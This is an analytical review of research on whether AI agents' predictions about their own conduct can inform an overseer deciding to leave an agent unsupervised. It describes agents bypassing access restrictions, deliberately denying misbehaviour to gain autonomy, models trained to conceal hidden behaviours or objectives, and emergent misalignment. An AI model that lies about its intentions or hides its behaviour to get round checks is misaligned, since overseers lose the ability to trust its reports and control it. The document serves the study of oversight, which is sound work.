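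They then gave the model four long tasks, each with instructions to pursue a second objective and keep it confidential. For example, it had to plan a day trip while sharing the user's location with a stranger indefinitely, or tutor someone while getting them to visit a suspicious website. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and one that it did not.

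The original GPT-4.1 never admitted having a hidden objective. The trained model's admissions had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that every case is caught with no false alarms. It falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. These figures imply that a denial has a likelihood ratio between 0.03 and 0.04, which would lower a 5% risk to about 0.2%. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original model. When the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to tell if caught, the share of true details recovered stayed about the same on three of the four tasks.

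This is much stronger evidence than any self-prediction has provided, and the training involved no hidden objectives. But the objective was written in the model's instructions, so an honest report required only repeating that text. The model also reported objectives that it had failed to carry out. The weekend agent has no secret instruction about the password. If it would use the password because that was the quickest way to finish, it has no text to disclose and may never have represented the choice internally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to objectives that a model learned in training.

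Their further experiments suggest why the honesty spread so far. When they trained the model only to admit errors that someone else had written into the conversation, it revealed no details of its objectives. When they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, and trained it to give the correct verdict on its answers instead of the one it believed, most of the effect disappeared. So the model seems to have learned to report its beliefs. That may be a problem for training on checked self-predictions, which will often reward an answer that contradicts what the model believes about itself, and so could make the model more accurate without making it more candid.

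The training also made the model less likely to obey its system instructions. It followed them over conflicting ones from the user 61% of the time, down from 72%. It may therefore have made some of its admissions because it was less inclined to obey the instruction to keep quiet. An overseer could instead leave the working agent untrained and question a trained copy that reads the agent's transcript. When Li and colleagues tried this, the copy still did much better than the original model, but it was no longer robust to the cover stories.

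### When nobody can check the answer

Training requires questions with known answers, but an overseer turns to self-predictions mainly when she can't find out the answer in time. Perez and Long suggest testing on held-out categories, which only partly solves the problem because she can only hold out categories that she can check. She might train the agent on questions about its formatting, test it on staged jobs with locked folders and find its predictions accurate. The weekend job would still differ from both in the features that make it hard to stage, such as its length.

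Accuracy is uneven even among questions that researchers can check. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such questions, including whether an edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. Strong models made simple mistakes on it. GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a misleading sentence to a maths problem would not change its answer, but the addition changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials.

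Reinforcement learning on questions of this kind improved the average score of three small open models on prompts from sources left out of training. Training on one type of question often helped with others, but the gains were uneven. Supervised training on the same data, where the model copies correct answers, did not reliably help with other types. The observer's main training was also supervised, but it used far more varied questions.

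Zeng and colleagues also created training questions from long conversations in which a simulated user tests an AI agent for behaviours such as self-preservation. The model had to predict how a judge would score its conduct if an earlier part of the conversation were changed. These questions are closer than most to the ones an overseer would ask, and they show that researchers can check answers to some questions about long interactions. Training on them alone improved two of the models on the short-question benchmark and made the third worse. The overseer needs accuracy to carry over in the opposite direction, from questions that are easy to check to conduct that is difficult to stage.

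Training may add little when the behaviour to be predicted is longer. Bai's *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* reports an experiment that trained small models to predict features of stories they were about to write, such as whether a lighthouse would be old. The trained models did only slightly better than the untrained ones, with accuracy on one set of questions rising from 44.3% to 47.7%.

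Training can also make a model's reports about itself accurate without making them more accurate than another model's predictions. When Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, though another pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction. If accuracy comes mostly from training and general ability, the overseer could train a stronger outside model on the agent's records and use its forecast instead. This would still meet the third view's requirement for training and checking, but the overseer would no longer have a reason to ask the agent.

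The overseer can usually find out by Monday what the agent did with the password, whereas nobody knows how to confirm the reports of pain that Perez and Long discuss. She can record the agent's prediction before each job, compare it with the outcome and build the track record that the third view requires, using real work instead of staged tests. The record would grow slowly. If the agent bypassed a restriction on 5% of weekends, a year of weekly jobs would give her two or three bypasses to compare with its predictions.

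## Whether accuracy on simple questions carries over to consequential behaviour

A record of one agent's weekend jobs takes years to build, so an overseer would like to rely on questions whose answers researchers can check in minutes. She can do that only if a model that predicts its short replies well can also predict what it will do with a password twenty hours into a job. Whether it can is the first of three questions on which views about self-predictions differ.

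### Single answers and behaviour rates

Binder and colleagues found that trained models predicted features of their own short answers better than another model could. Blandfort and Pawar found no such advantage when models predicted how often they would misbehave. Both results can be right because the tasks require different abilities.

A language model produces each word with one pass through its layers. For a question about one short answer, that pass can include the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose. But suppose someone asks how often the model would give way if users disputed its answers to a hundred law questions. The rate depends on the model's replies in all hundred cases, and the pass that processes the question computes none of them. The model can state the rate only if it works through the cases one by one or if training left it a summary of how it would respond.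 Blandfort and Pawar doubt that training leaves such a summary.

This explanation, which Blandfort and Pawar conjectured, is incomplete. When they showed models the exact test items, each prediction concerned a single answer, yet models still predicted themselves hardly better than they predicted other models. Binder and colleagues had trained their models to predict themselves, which probably accounts for part of the difference between the two studies' results.

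Models trained on risky choices or insecure code are an exception to this explanation, because they could often describe the tendency they had acquired even though it covered many situations. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced this effect with steering vectors, which suggests why. A vector that acts in every forward pass also acts when the model answers a question about the tendency, so the model may not need a stored summary of it. The weekend agent's willingness to use the password probably isn't constant in this way, because it likely depends on details that the agent can't see on Friday.

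### Modelling oneself and observing oneself

Self-modelling requires only correct predictions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reserves the term "introspective awareness" for answers about an internal state that meet four conditions. The answer must be accurate and must change if the state changes. The model must not get the answer by rereading its own output, and it must have registered the state as its own before putting it into words.

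In one experiment, Lindsey put a random word, such as "bread", into a model's response and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's activations at an earlier point in the conversation, the model was more likely to claim that it had meant to say the word. Its answer seems to have depended on observing a trace of what it had been about to say, and not only on working out afresh what it would have said.

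On Friday evening the agent has no such trace to consult, because the computation that will choose Saturday's command has not happened yet. Even a model with excellent access to its current states would have to predict that command from a self-model. Lindsey interprets the findings of Binder and colleagues similarly. He thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to its own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

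A model's self-model can also fail to match the behaviour it describes. Lindsey cites a case study in which the mechanism a model used to judge whether it knew of a person or thing appeared to work separately from the one it used to retrieve the facts. An agent might similarly have one mechanism for answering questions about its restrictions and another for choosing commands, and training could improve the answers without changing the commands. An overseer therefore needs evidence of how the agent behaves on tasks closer to its job.

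### Predicting refusals

Whether a model refuses a harmful request matters more than the second letter of a word, and researchers can check it just as quickly. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The requests ranged from safe educational questions to clearly harmful ones. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new context that didn't include the prediction.

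Gondil separates how well a model distinguishes requests it will refuse from requests it will answer from which outcome it tends to predict. The first measure, sensitivity (d′), is calculated by treating the model's evidence that it will refuse as a score with a bell-shaped distribution. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average scores of requests the model refuses and requests it answers. At a sensitivity of 0, the model is guessing. An unbiased model is right about 69% of the time at a sensitivity of 1 and 93% of the time at 3. The second measure, bias, is negative if the model leans towards predicting refusal and positive if it leans towards predicting compliance.

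| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Bias | Accuracy at top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | +0.33 | 98.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | +0.18 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | 76.3% |

Llama was about as sensitive as Sonnet 4.5 but much less accurate, because it predicted that it would refuse many requests that it went on to answer. Since these errors tended in the same direction, an overseer who had a record of them could correct for them.

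These figures imply that a prediction of refusal is far stronger evidence than the denial in the weekend example. Sonnet 4.5's sensitivity and bias imply that it predicted about 90% of its refusals and wrongly predicted refusal for about 2.5% of the requests it answered. The prediction "I would refuse" therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.03 for the model helping. It would lower an overseer's estimate of the chance that the model would help with a harmful request from 5% to about 0.15%.

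But most of the requests that models answered were harmless, and a model can easily predict that it will answer those. On requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others, sensitivity fell to between 0.5 and 2.1. At GPT-5.2's lowest value, 0.51, an unbiased prediction of refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 0.66 and would lower a 5% risk only to 3.4%. An overseer is more likely to ask about doubtful cases than obvious ones, so these lower sensitivities are the better guide.

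Some models' confidence ratings helped identify which of their predictions were right. Sonnet 4.5 gave its top rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were right. Its overall accuracy implies that about 80% of the rest were right, so a company could send the lower-rated predictions to a human reviewer. With Llama, selecting the most confident predictions lowered accuracy. GPT-5.2 gave its top rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. An overseer can't know whether a model's ratings are useful until she has checked some of its predictions.

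Gondil did not compare the models with an outside forecaster, but the study's labels allow a benchmark. The models refused 0.3% of the requests labelled borderline and 57% of those labelled likely harmful. The likely harmful requests made up a sixth of the total. If the models always refused the clearly harmful requests and always answered the safe ones, a forecaster who predicted refusal for everything labelled likely or clearly harmful, and compliance for everything else, would be right about 93% of the time. That equals Sonnet 4's accuracy and beats GPT-5.2's and Llama's. The benchmark is approximate because refusal rates vary between models, but it suggests that general knowledge of what AI models refuse could produce most of this accuracy.

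Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals, and GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8% if only full refusals count. With three wordings per request, the refusal rate can normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Few requests would therefore have a rate close to 50% in any case, but Gondil takes their near absence as a sign that models rarely waver.

The refusal study tests something that developers care about, and it would be good evidence about a chatbot that receives similar requests, but it is weaker evidence about the weekend job. Each model saw the exact request before predicting, and a refusal usually shows in the first few words of a reply, so the models were again predicting a property of one answer. Accuracy also varied by topic. The Claude models were almost always right about hate speech, where Gondil thinks safety training is most explicit. Every model was right only 86% to 92% of the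 time about weapons, where legitimate and harmful uses overlap. Using a password from a script is more like the weapons requests, because administrators sometimes do it for good reasons.

### Intentions in the same conversation and in a new one

Psychologists have long compared what people say they intend with what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, made the same comparison with eleven models on four tasks. They used the Theory of Planned Behaviour, a framework in which each question is about one specific action in one setting. For example, a model rated how much it agreed that it intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game, and then played the game. Neither part of the test included an instruction to act consistently.

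The researchers repeated this for each model under about 54 combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and questionnaire versions, and correlated the stated attitudes or intentions with the behaviour. In one setup, the model answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation. In the other, it did the task in a new conversation with no record of its answers. The last column of the table shows how consistent the behaviour was between the two setups.

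| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers had an average correlation of +0.40 with their behaviour across the three tasks that involve deliberate choice (all except implicit bias). The researchers compare this with a correlation of about 0.47 between people's intentions and behaviour, though earlier reviews found values from about 0.25 to 0.50. Questionnaire answers thus explain about 16% of the variation in the models' behaviour, while intentions explain about 22% of the variation in people's.

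The comparison favours the models, because a model in the same conversation has its questionnaire answers in its context, while people in such studies can at most remember theirs. The overseer asks her question on Friday and starts the job in a new session, so the figures for separate conversations apply to her case. Only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

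The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly stable between the two versions of the test (+0.59), but their behaviour was not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been shaping the behaviour, and that stated intentions predict behaviour in a new conversation only if something outside the conversation, such as training, fixes that behaviour. An overseer could check whether an agent's behaviour is stable before asking for any prediction, by changing unrelated details of the prompt. If the agent then treats the same locked folder differently, a prediction made without those details can't be very accurate.

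In the test of implicit bias, models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes produced more stereotyped associations in both versions. These stated intentions are informative, but an overseer who took them at face value would move her estimate in the wrong direction. She could use them only if a track record had shown her whether stronger intentions go with more or less stereotyping.

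The wording of the questions mattered too. Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models a standard questionnaire about broad personality traits, and the answers barely correlated with behaviour, even in the same conversation. Asking the models to adopt detailed characters made their self-descriptions more stable across conversations but did not restore the lost correlations for any model. A company that gives its agent a conscientious persona may therefore make its promises of good conduct more consistent without improving how it behaves.

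These tasks are still short, and the correlations measure how behaviour varies with a model's settings, not from one job to another. But the results show that a model's answer may not carry over to the next conversation, even without tools or thousands of commands.

### From preferences to conduct

An overseer may also infer what an agent will do from what it says it prefers. A model that says it would rather respect access restrictions has not predicted that it will, but both statements would reassure the overseer for similar reasons. Researchers have tested stated preferences in settings closer to agents' work than those in which they have tested self-predictions.

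*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, had five frontier models choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. Each model's choices produced a ranking that closely matched the one it gave when asked directly. The researchers then tested whether the ranking affected the model's behaviour in separate sessions.

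When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' preferences predicted their advice almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. But this question nearly repeated the original one, and the user acknowledged that the choice was subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. When the models could refuse to advise, they refused more often for recipients they liked less, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

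The effects nearly vanished when the models performed a task. The models answered reading-comprehension questions after being told that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. In one of the models that did better, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

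Slama and colleagues found no effect on two sets of agent tasks, general assistance and hacking challenges, but they caution that the test could have missed a small one. On the general tasks, each model had 1,325 runs for its five favourite recipients and 1,325 for its five least favourite. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference in success rates could be as large as 2 percentage points, more than three times the effect on reading comprehension.

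*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and a ranking fitted to some of each model's choices predicted 94% of the rest. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won, and that outcome came from either the top or the bottom of the model's ranking.

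Judges who had not seen the outcomes preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time (interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models were able to write better, since judges preferred their texts 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the need for a strong performance. The texts were worse when success was tied to a harmful cause, and beat texts written for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained all the models to avoid, so an outside forecaster could have predicted this effect without asking any model what it preferred.

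Choices in games showed a similar gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models appeared more concerned about a partner's payoff and the environment when answering single questions than when playing strategic games. The difference is in the same flattering direction as the one Blandfort and Pawar found in self-predictions. Some of these gaps may come from the test method. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) point out that most such tests force a model to choose between two options, and argue that the way researchers pose the question shapes the gap they measure.

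None of this directly refutes self-prediction. Zhou and Ackerman didn't ask models whether they would write better essays for causes they favoured, and a model that answered "no" would have been right. Effort also differs from the choices that worry an overseer. A model trained to be helpful may work equally hard for everyone and still follow its own preferences when its instructions leave a choice open, as the donation advice suggests. But the studies do show that an overseer can't predict a model's conduct from a consistent preference without evidence connecting the two.

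### From a described situation to an agent's job

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers about described situations don't represent what agents do. Drawing conclusions about an agent from a questionnaire assumes that the model's answers match its behaviour once it has a scaffold, the software that connects it to tools, memory and instructions. They identify four differences between answering a questionnaire and acting as an agent that make this assumption doubtful.

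| Difference | The question on Friday | The job on Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A few sentences that state the dilemma | Thousands of lines of output, most of them irrelevant |
| Available actions | "I would" or "I would not" | Any sequence of commands the server accepts |
| Interaction | One reply | Each command changes what the agent sees next |
| Internal processing | Often an immediate answer | Written plans, stored notes and retrieved files |

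The difference in inputs matters because models often change their answers when the wording changes in ways that shouldn't matter. If an agent predicts that it would stop when the overseer writes "locked folder" but continue when she describes the same situation as a "permission error", at least one prediction is wrong. She can easily check for this by asking the question in several wordings. Disagreement is a reason to give the answers less weight, though agreement would not prove them right.

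The actions available to an agent matter because a scaffold lets it assemble harmful conduct from steps that each look harmless. The agent might list the files in a directory, open a script to see why a backup failed, copy a line into a configuration file and run the job again, without ever facing the choice that the overseer described to it. Errors can also compound over a long interaction, because models make more mistakes when their earlier output contains mistakes.

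The most relevant evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is a comparison of the same models with and without a scaffold. Models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even when nobody had tried to trick them. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. So even if a model correctly predicted its refusals in Gondil's experiment, an overseer could be wrong to expect the same refusals from an agent built on it.

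Some of their other evidence is less relevant. They report, for example, that a simple scaffold raised success on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, but it is only weak evidence about whether they change what a model is inclined to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open, and they accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for systems that only chat.

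To predict how it would act as an agent, a model would have to simulate the situation and combine that with an accurate model of itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that rare cases make this especially hard. Suppose the agent would use the password only if the script was in the same directory as the locked folder, which happens in one in 200 versions of the weekend. If it imagined twenty random versions before answering, it would miss the dangerous case about 90% of the time.

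Research on people gives some reason to expect a gap between hypothetical answers and real behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which people's answers to hypothetical moral problems differed more from their real decisions when the problems were described with less context. In another study, answers to dilemmas like the trolley problem did not predict what people did in a real version. The gap may be larger for a model, because it begins training on text written before it existed, while people have years of experience of their own conduct.

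An overseer can narrow several of these differences by questioning the agent inside its own scaffold, with the same tools and memory, letting it plan before it answers, and showing it a real log from an earlier job. The difference in interaction remains, because the agent's situation on Saturday night will depend on what it and the servers have done by then. In Blandfort and Pawar's airline evaluation, models that saw the opening of each long exchange still predicted their own behaviour poorly.

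### What an unreliable answer is still worth

The best reply to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young is that an answer with imperfect validity deserves less weight, but still some. Psychologists use questionnaires that explain only a fifth of the variation in behaviour, and doctors still consider symptoms that often mislead. If anything that influenced the agent's answer on Friday also affects its commands on Saturday, an overseer who ignores the answer loses some information.

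A simple calculation shows how quickly the weight on a model's prediction falls. Suppose that 10% of the models that would misbehave in a described situation deny that they would, and 98% of the models that would not misbehave also deny it. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.10, close to the value for GPT-5.2's and Sonnet 4's predictions of refusal. Suppose also that some agents' answers are equally informative about their conduct on real jobs, while the other agents deny misbehaviour 98% of the time whatever they would do. The overseer again starts from a 5% risk of misbehaviour.

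| Share of agents whose answers reflect their conduct on the job | Likelihood ratio of a denial | Risk after a denial |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 2.8% |
| 20% | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| 0% | 1 | 5.0% |

In this example, a share of only 6% would bring the risk below the overseer's 4.8% threshold, and she would leave the agent unsupervised. That supports the claim that weak evidence can matter. But nobody has measured the share for long agent jobs, so an overseer who assumes it is "small but not zero" could decide the case with a number she made up.

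The reply also depends on a model's answers and conduct being related in the expected direction, and for implicit bias they were not. Even a partly valid answer may give her no information beyond the outside forecast she already has. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young ask for proof of validity before anyone relies on such answers. Because results vary so much between models and tasks, that is the safer rule when an answer would be used to reduce supervision.

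### A test on long jobs

Researchers could settle the question by recording a model's self-predictions before long agent runs and scoring them against outside forecasts of the same runs. None of the experiments above did this. Each used short replies, compared preferences instead of predictions, or lacked an outside forecaster.

Before each job, researchers would give the agent a full description and ask for the probability of several specific events. They would store the answers where the agent could not read them during the job. Another model would make the same forecasts from the same description and records of past jobs. The agent would also predict what capable agents in general would do, and the base rate would serve as a fourth forecast. Afterwards, the researchers could compare Brier scores and use regression to test whether the agent's predictions about itself added information to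 the other three forecasts.

The events should include common, harmless ones, such as whether the agent asks for help, repeats a command after an error or writes outside its assigned folder. Blandfort and Pawar found a partial correlation of 0.12 when models saw the exact items. If the self-predictions had the same partial correlation with behaviour, researchers would need about 280 independent jobs for the estimate to reach twice its standard error. At a bypass rate of 5%, only 14 of those jobs would include a bypass, too few to judge predictions of bypasses separately.

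Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest including models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a dangerous behaviour, in order to get more of the rare cases. If agents known to bypass restrictions gave the same predictions as the others, asking the question would have failed to reveal that behaviour. They propose running this test under several scaffolds and in many situations, and adding models that acquired the behaviour without anyone intending it.

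The jobs should also vary in length, from about ten commands to several thousand. The explanation that separates single answers from behaviour rates implies that an agent's advantage over outside forecasters should shrink as a job gets longer. If the advantage disappeared after the first few dozen commands, success on short questions would be no reason to give extra weight to the agent's answer about the weekend. If it lasted into jobs of several thousand commands, the overseer could use the test results to decide how much weight to give that answer, at least for the kinds of event tested.

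## Whether a model would misreport, and why admissions and denials weigh differently

In a research test on long jobs, an agent's prediction has no consequences for the agent, but on Friday evening the overseer uses its answer to help decide whether to let it run unattended with a password within reach. If some agents answer differently when a permission depends on it, a good record in research tests could mislead her. The second disagreement about self-predictions is over whether agents do this.

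### Three ways a denial can be false

Suppose the agent denies that it would bypass the restriction, then bypasses it on Saturday. It may have had no information when it answered that indicated what it would do. It may have had that information, but a trained habit of giving flattering answers overrode it. Or it may have deliberately misreported, expecting to use the password but denying it so that it could run unattended.

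The overseer can reduce the agent's ignorance by showing it a full log of a similar job, and she can avoid some of the effect of habit by asking what capable agents in general would do. Neither step helps against an agent that has worked out which answer will get it the permission. Ignorance and habit also affect dangerous and harmless agents alike, but only dangerous agents have to lie to get this permission, so deliberate misreporting is concentrated among the agents she most needs to find.

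A false denial rarely shows why the model made it. Models predict less misbehaviour for themselves than for other AI agents, which could reflect either habit or deliberate misreporting. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* suggests habit, since models asked general questions about themselves tend to give stock answers such as "I am helpful and harmless". It also cites a method that Casademunt and colleagues use to distinguish concealment from ignorance. They count a model as knowing a hidden fact if it sometimes reveals that fact under some conditions.

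### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it affects payoffs only through the listener's response. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed messages from a sender with private information to a receiver whose decision affects them both. They showed that, in a sense, messages are more informative when the two parties' preferences are more similar.

To see what happens when preferences conflict, consider dangerous agents, which would use the password, and harmless agents, which would not. Each agent knows its own type, and both types want to run unattended. Suppose a denial lowered the overseer's estimate of the risk enough for her to leave the agent alone. Every dangerous agent would then deny, because denying carries no penalty. The likelihood ratio of a denial would therefore be 1 divided by the denial rate among harmless agents. That ratio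 is at least 1, so a denial can't lower her estimate. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general result that messages carry no information in equilibrium if the receiver has two options and the sender always wants the same one.

When preferences conflict only partly, the sender can still convey some information. Wolitzky works through a case in which the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be off by a fixed amount. Suppose an agent's bypass rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the agent wants the overseer's estimate to be 10 points too low. It cannot credibly give an exact figure, because she would expect it to understate the rate. It can credibly tell her only whether the rate is above or below 70%. An agent at exactly 70% would like her to believe 60%, which is equally far from the averages of the two ranges (35% and 85%), so it has no reason to prefer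 either message. If the agent wants her estimate to be at least 25 points too low, she learns nothing from its answer.

The theory assumes that the agent knows its type and cares about getting the permission, and both assumptions may be false of current models. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and claims that cannot be false at the other. Developers train models to be honest, which might put an agent somewhere in between by making it averse to lying. If that aversion outweighed what a dangerous agent would gain from running unattended, the agent would admit that it would use the password.

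### A record made when nothing was at stake

In the overseer's original example, 10% of dangerous agents admitted they would bypass the restriction, compared with 1% of harmless ones. Now suppose that only 1% of dangerous agents admit it.

| | Deny it | Admit it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would bypass the restriction | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Would not | 1,881 | 19 | 1,900 |
| Total | 1,980 | 20 | 2,000 |

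Of the 1,980 agents that deny they would misbehave, 99 are dangerous, and of the 20 that admit it, one is. Both rates are 5%, so each answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the overseer learns nothing from asking. The value of the question therefore depends on how often agents that would misbehave deny it.

A good record on harmless questions does not show that rate. Suppose the agent has answered 500 questions about its own conduct, such as whether it would write its log as a table, and got 97% of them right. An honest agent and one that lies only when a permission depends on the answer would be equally likely to produce this record, so it doesn't help her tell which one she has. The agent had nothing to gain by lying on these questions, so even a slight disincentive to lie would have been enough to keep it honest.

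To measure the rate directly, researchers need models that they know would misbehave. Since such models are hard to find, researchers make them.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They trained each model either on conversations that displayed its behaviour or on documents that described it. The models often readily confessed when asked. The researchers considered this unrealistic for a model that might conceal its misalignment, so they also trained the models not to confess. The models then confessed far less often but still showed the behaviours.

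How often the models confessed depended on how they were trained to conceal their behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, questioned two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The first group, 14 models trained only to imitate unrevealing answers, confessed on average in about 4% of responses under an ordinary system prompt and 22% under the most direct one. The second group's training also penalised confessions, and no model in it confessed in more than 1% of responses, even under the most direct prompt.

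The researchers then trained a fresh copy of Llama on each secretive model's answers to everyday questions, a process called distillation. The copies picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the secrecy. Copies of the first group confessed under the direct prompt at rates that peaked at 65% on average. A copy of a model with no hidden behaviour gave answers matching each of twelve of the behaviours at most 1.5% of the time.

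If the rate of false admissions is 1.5%, an overseer with a 5% prior would reach very different conclusions depending on which model she questioned.

| Model questioned | True admissions | Risk after a denial | Risk after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on a secretive model's answers | 65% | 1.8% | 70% |
| Secretive model, trained on unrevealing answers | 22% | 4.0% | 44% |
| Secretive model, also penalised for confessing | 1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |

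The hidden behaviours were the same in every row, so these differences come from how researchers trained and questioned the models. The overseer doesn't know which row matches her own agent, so she can't apply a denial rate from one study to it. In the last row, an admission would even lower her estimate that the agent is dangerous, because harmless models admit slightly more often than dangerous ones.

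Some of these denials may not have been lies. Prasanna and colleagues think the stronger training removed much of the models' awareness of their own behaviour, which would mean they denied it out of ignorance. Other models may have denied a behaviour they barely had. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked thirteen AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

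More importantly, all these models learned to deny by copying denials or being penalised for confessions. None had to work out that denying something would get it permission. The results show how training can produce a habit of denial, but they are weak evidence of how often a model would lie for its own reasons.

Distillation might still help an overseer who suspects her agent of lying, because she could question a copy trained on the agent's everyday output. Prasanna and colleagues found much smaller gains when the copy came from a smaller Llama model or when the original had received the stronger training. The approach also assumes that a weaker copy would be worse at hiding what it inherited.

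### Models with no reason to hide

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested models that had not been trained to conceal their behaviour. Seven versions of Qwen3-14B each had a hidden behaviour, such as slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes, and an eighth had none. For each version, the researchers trained a small add-on called an adapter on the data used to instil its behaviour. The adapter keeps the internal pattern associated with the behaviour active while the model answers questions about itself.

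They asked 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behaviour. The average success rate was 66%, compared with 39% for the adapter by Shenoy and colleagues, which learns from a collection of other models. The reports also seemed to reflect what a model did, not just what its training data contained. A model being trained to switch into French on a secret cue described this behaviour on at most 8% of questions when it had barely learned to do it, and on more than half after it had learned.

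In 29% of answers, the model described a distinctive behaviour that it didn't have, down from 59% with the older adapter. If such errors were independent, five answers to one question would include at least one invented behaviour about 82% of the time, so an auditor who accepts the best of five answers also has to sort through many false leads. Even correct reports often named the wrong trigger. False alarms about one specific act, such as using a found password, should be rarer, because most invented behaviours would be about something else.

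The researchers counted the model with no hidden behaviour as correct when it described its harmless tendency to give thorough answers, which it did on 55% of questions without an adapter and 72% with one. Its results therefore don't provide a clean false-alarm rate.

Such adapters may reduce false denials caused by ignorance or habit. The study did not test them on a model with a motive to lie. An overseer also needs the agent's training data to train one.

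Other misaligned models describe themselves as harmful without any adapter. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 samples of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in many unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

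At each stage, the researchers scored the harmfulness of the models' responses to 320 provocative prompts, using the worst of ten responses to each. They also asked the models to rate themselves on six traits, such as whether they were harmless or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average self-rating was 0.04 for the original models, 0.53 for the misaligned ones and 0.19 after retraining. Across 15 versions, the rank correlation between measured harmfulness and the models' ratings of their own harmfulness was 0.79. The researchers did not calculate a false-alarm rate, but the original models' low self-ratings suggest false alarms were rare.

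In a second set of questions, which came closer to self-prediction, models had to choose between a harmless and a harmful course of action in a described situation. The original models showed no measurable preference for the harmful one. Models misaligned by wrong trivia chose it 92% of the time, and models misaligned by insecure code 19%. If the overseer treated harmful choices as admissions and harmless ones as denials, a denial would lower her 5% estimate to 0.4% for an agent resembling the trivia models and to 4.1% for one resembling the code models. The code models were less harmful than the trivia models, but still far more harmful than their answers suggested.

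Retraining the trivia models on the correct answers produced a more worrying mismatch. Their average harmfulness was still 0.43 afterwards, but their self-ratings of harmfulness had dropped to 0.14. The two smaller models accounted for most of this gap. An overseer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

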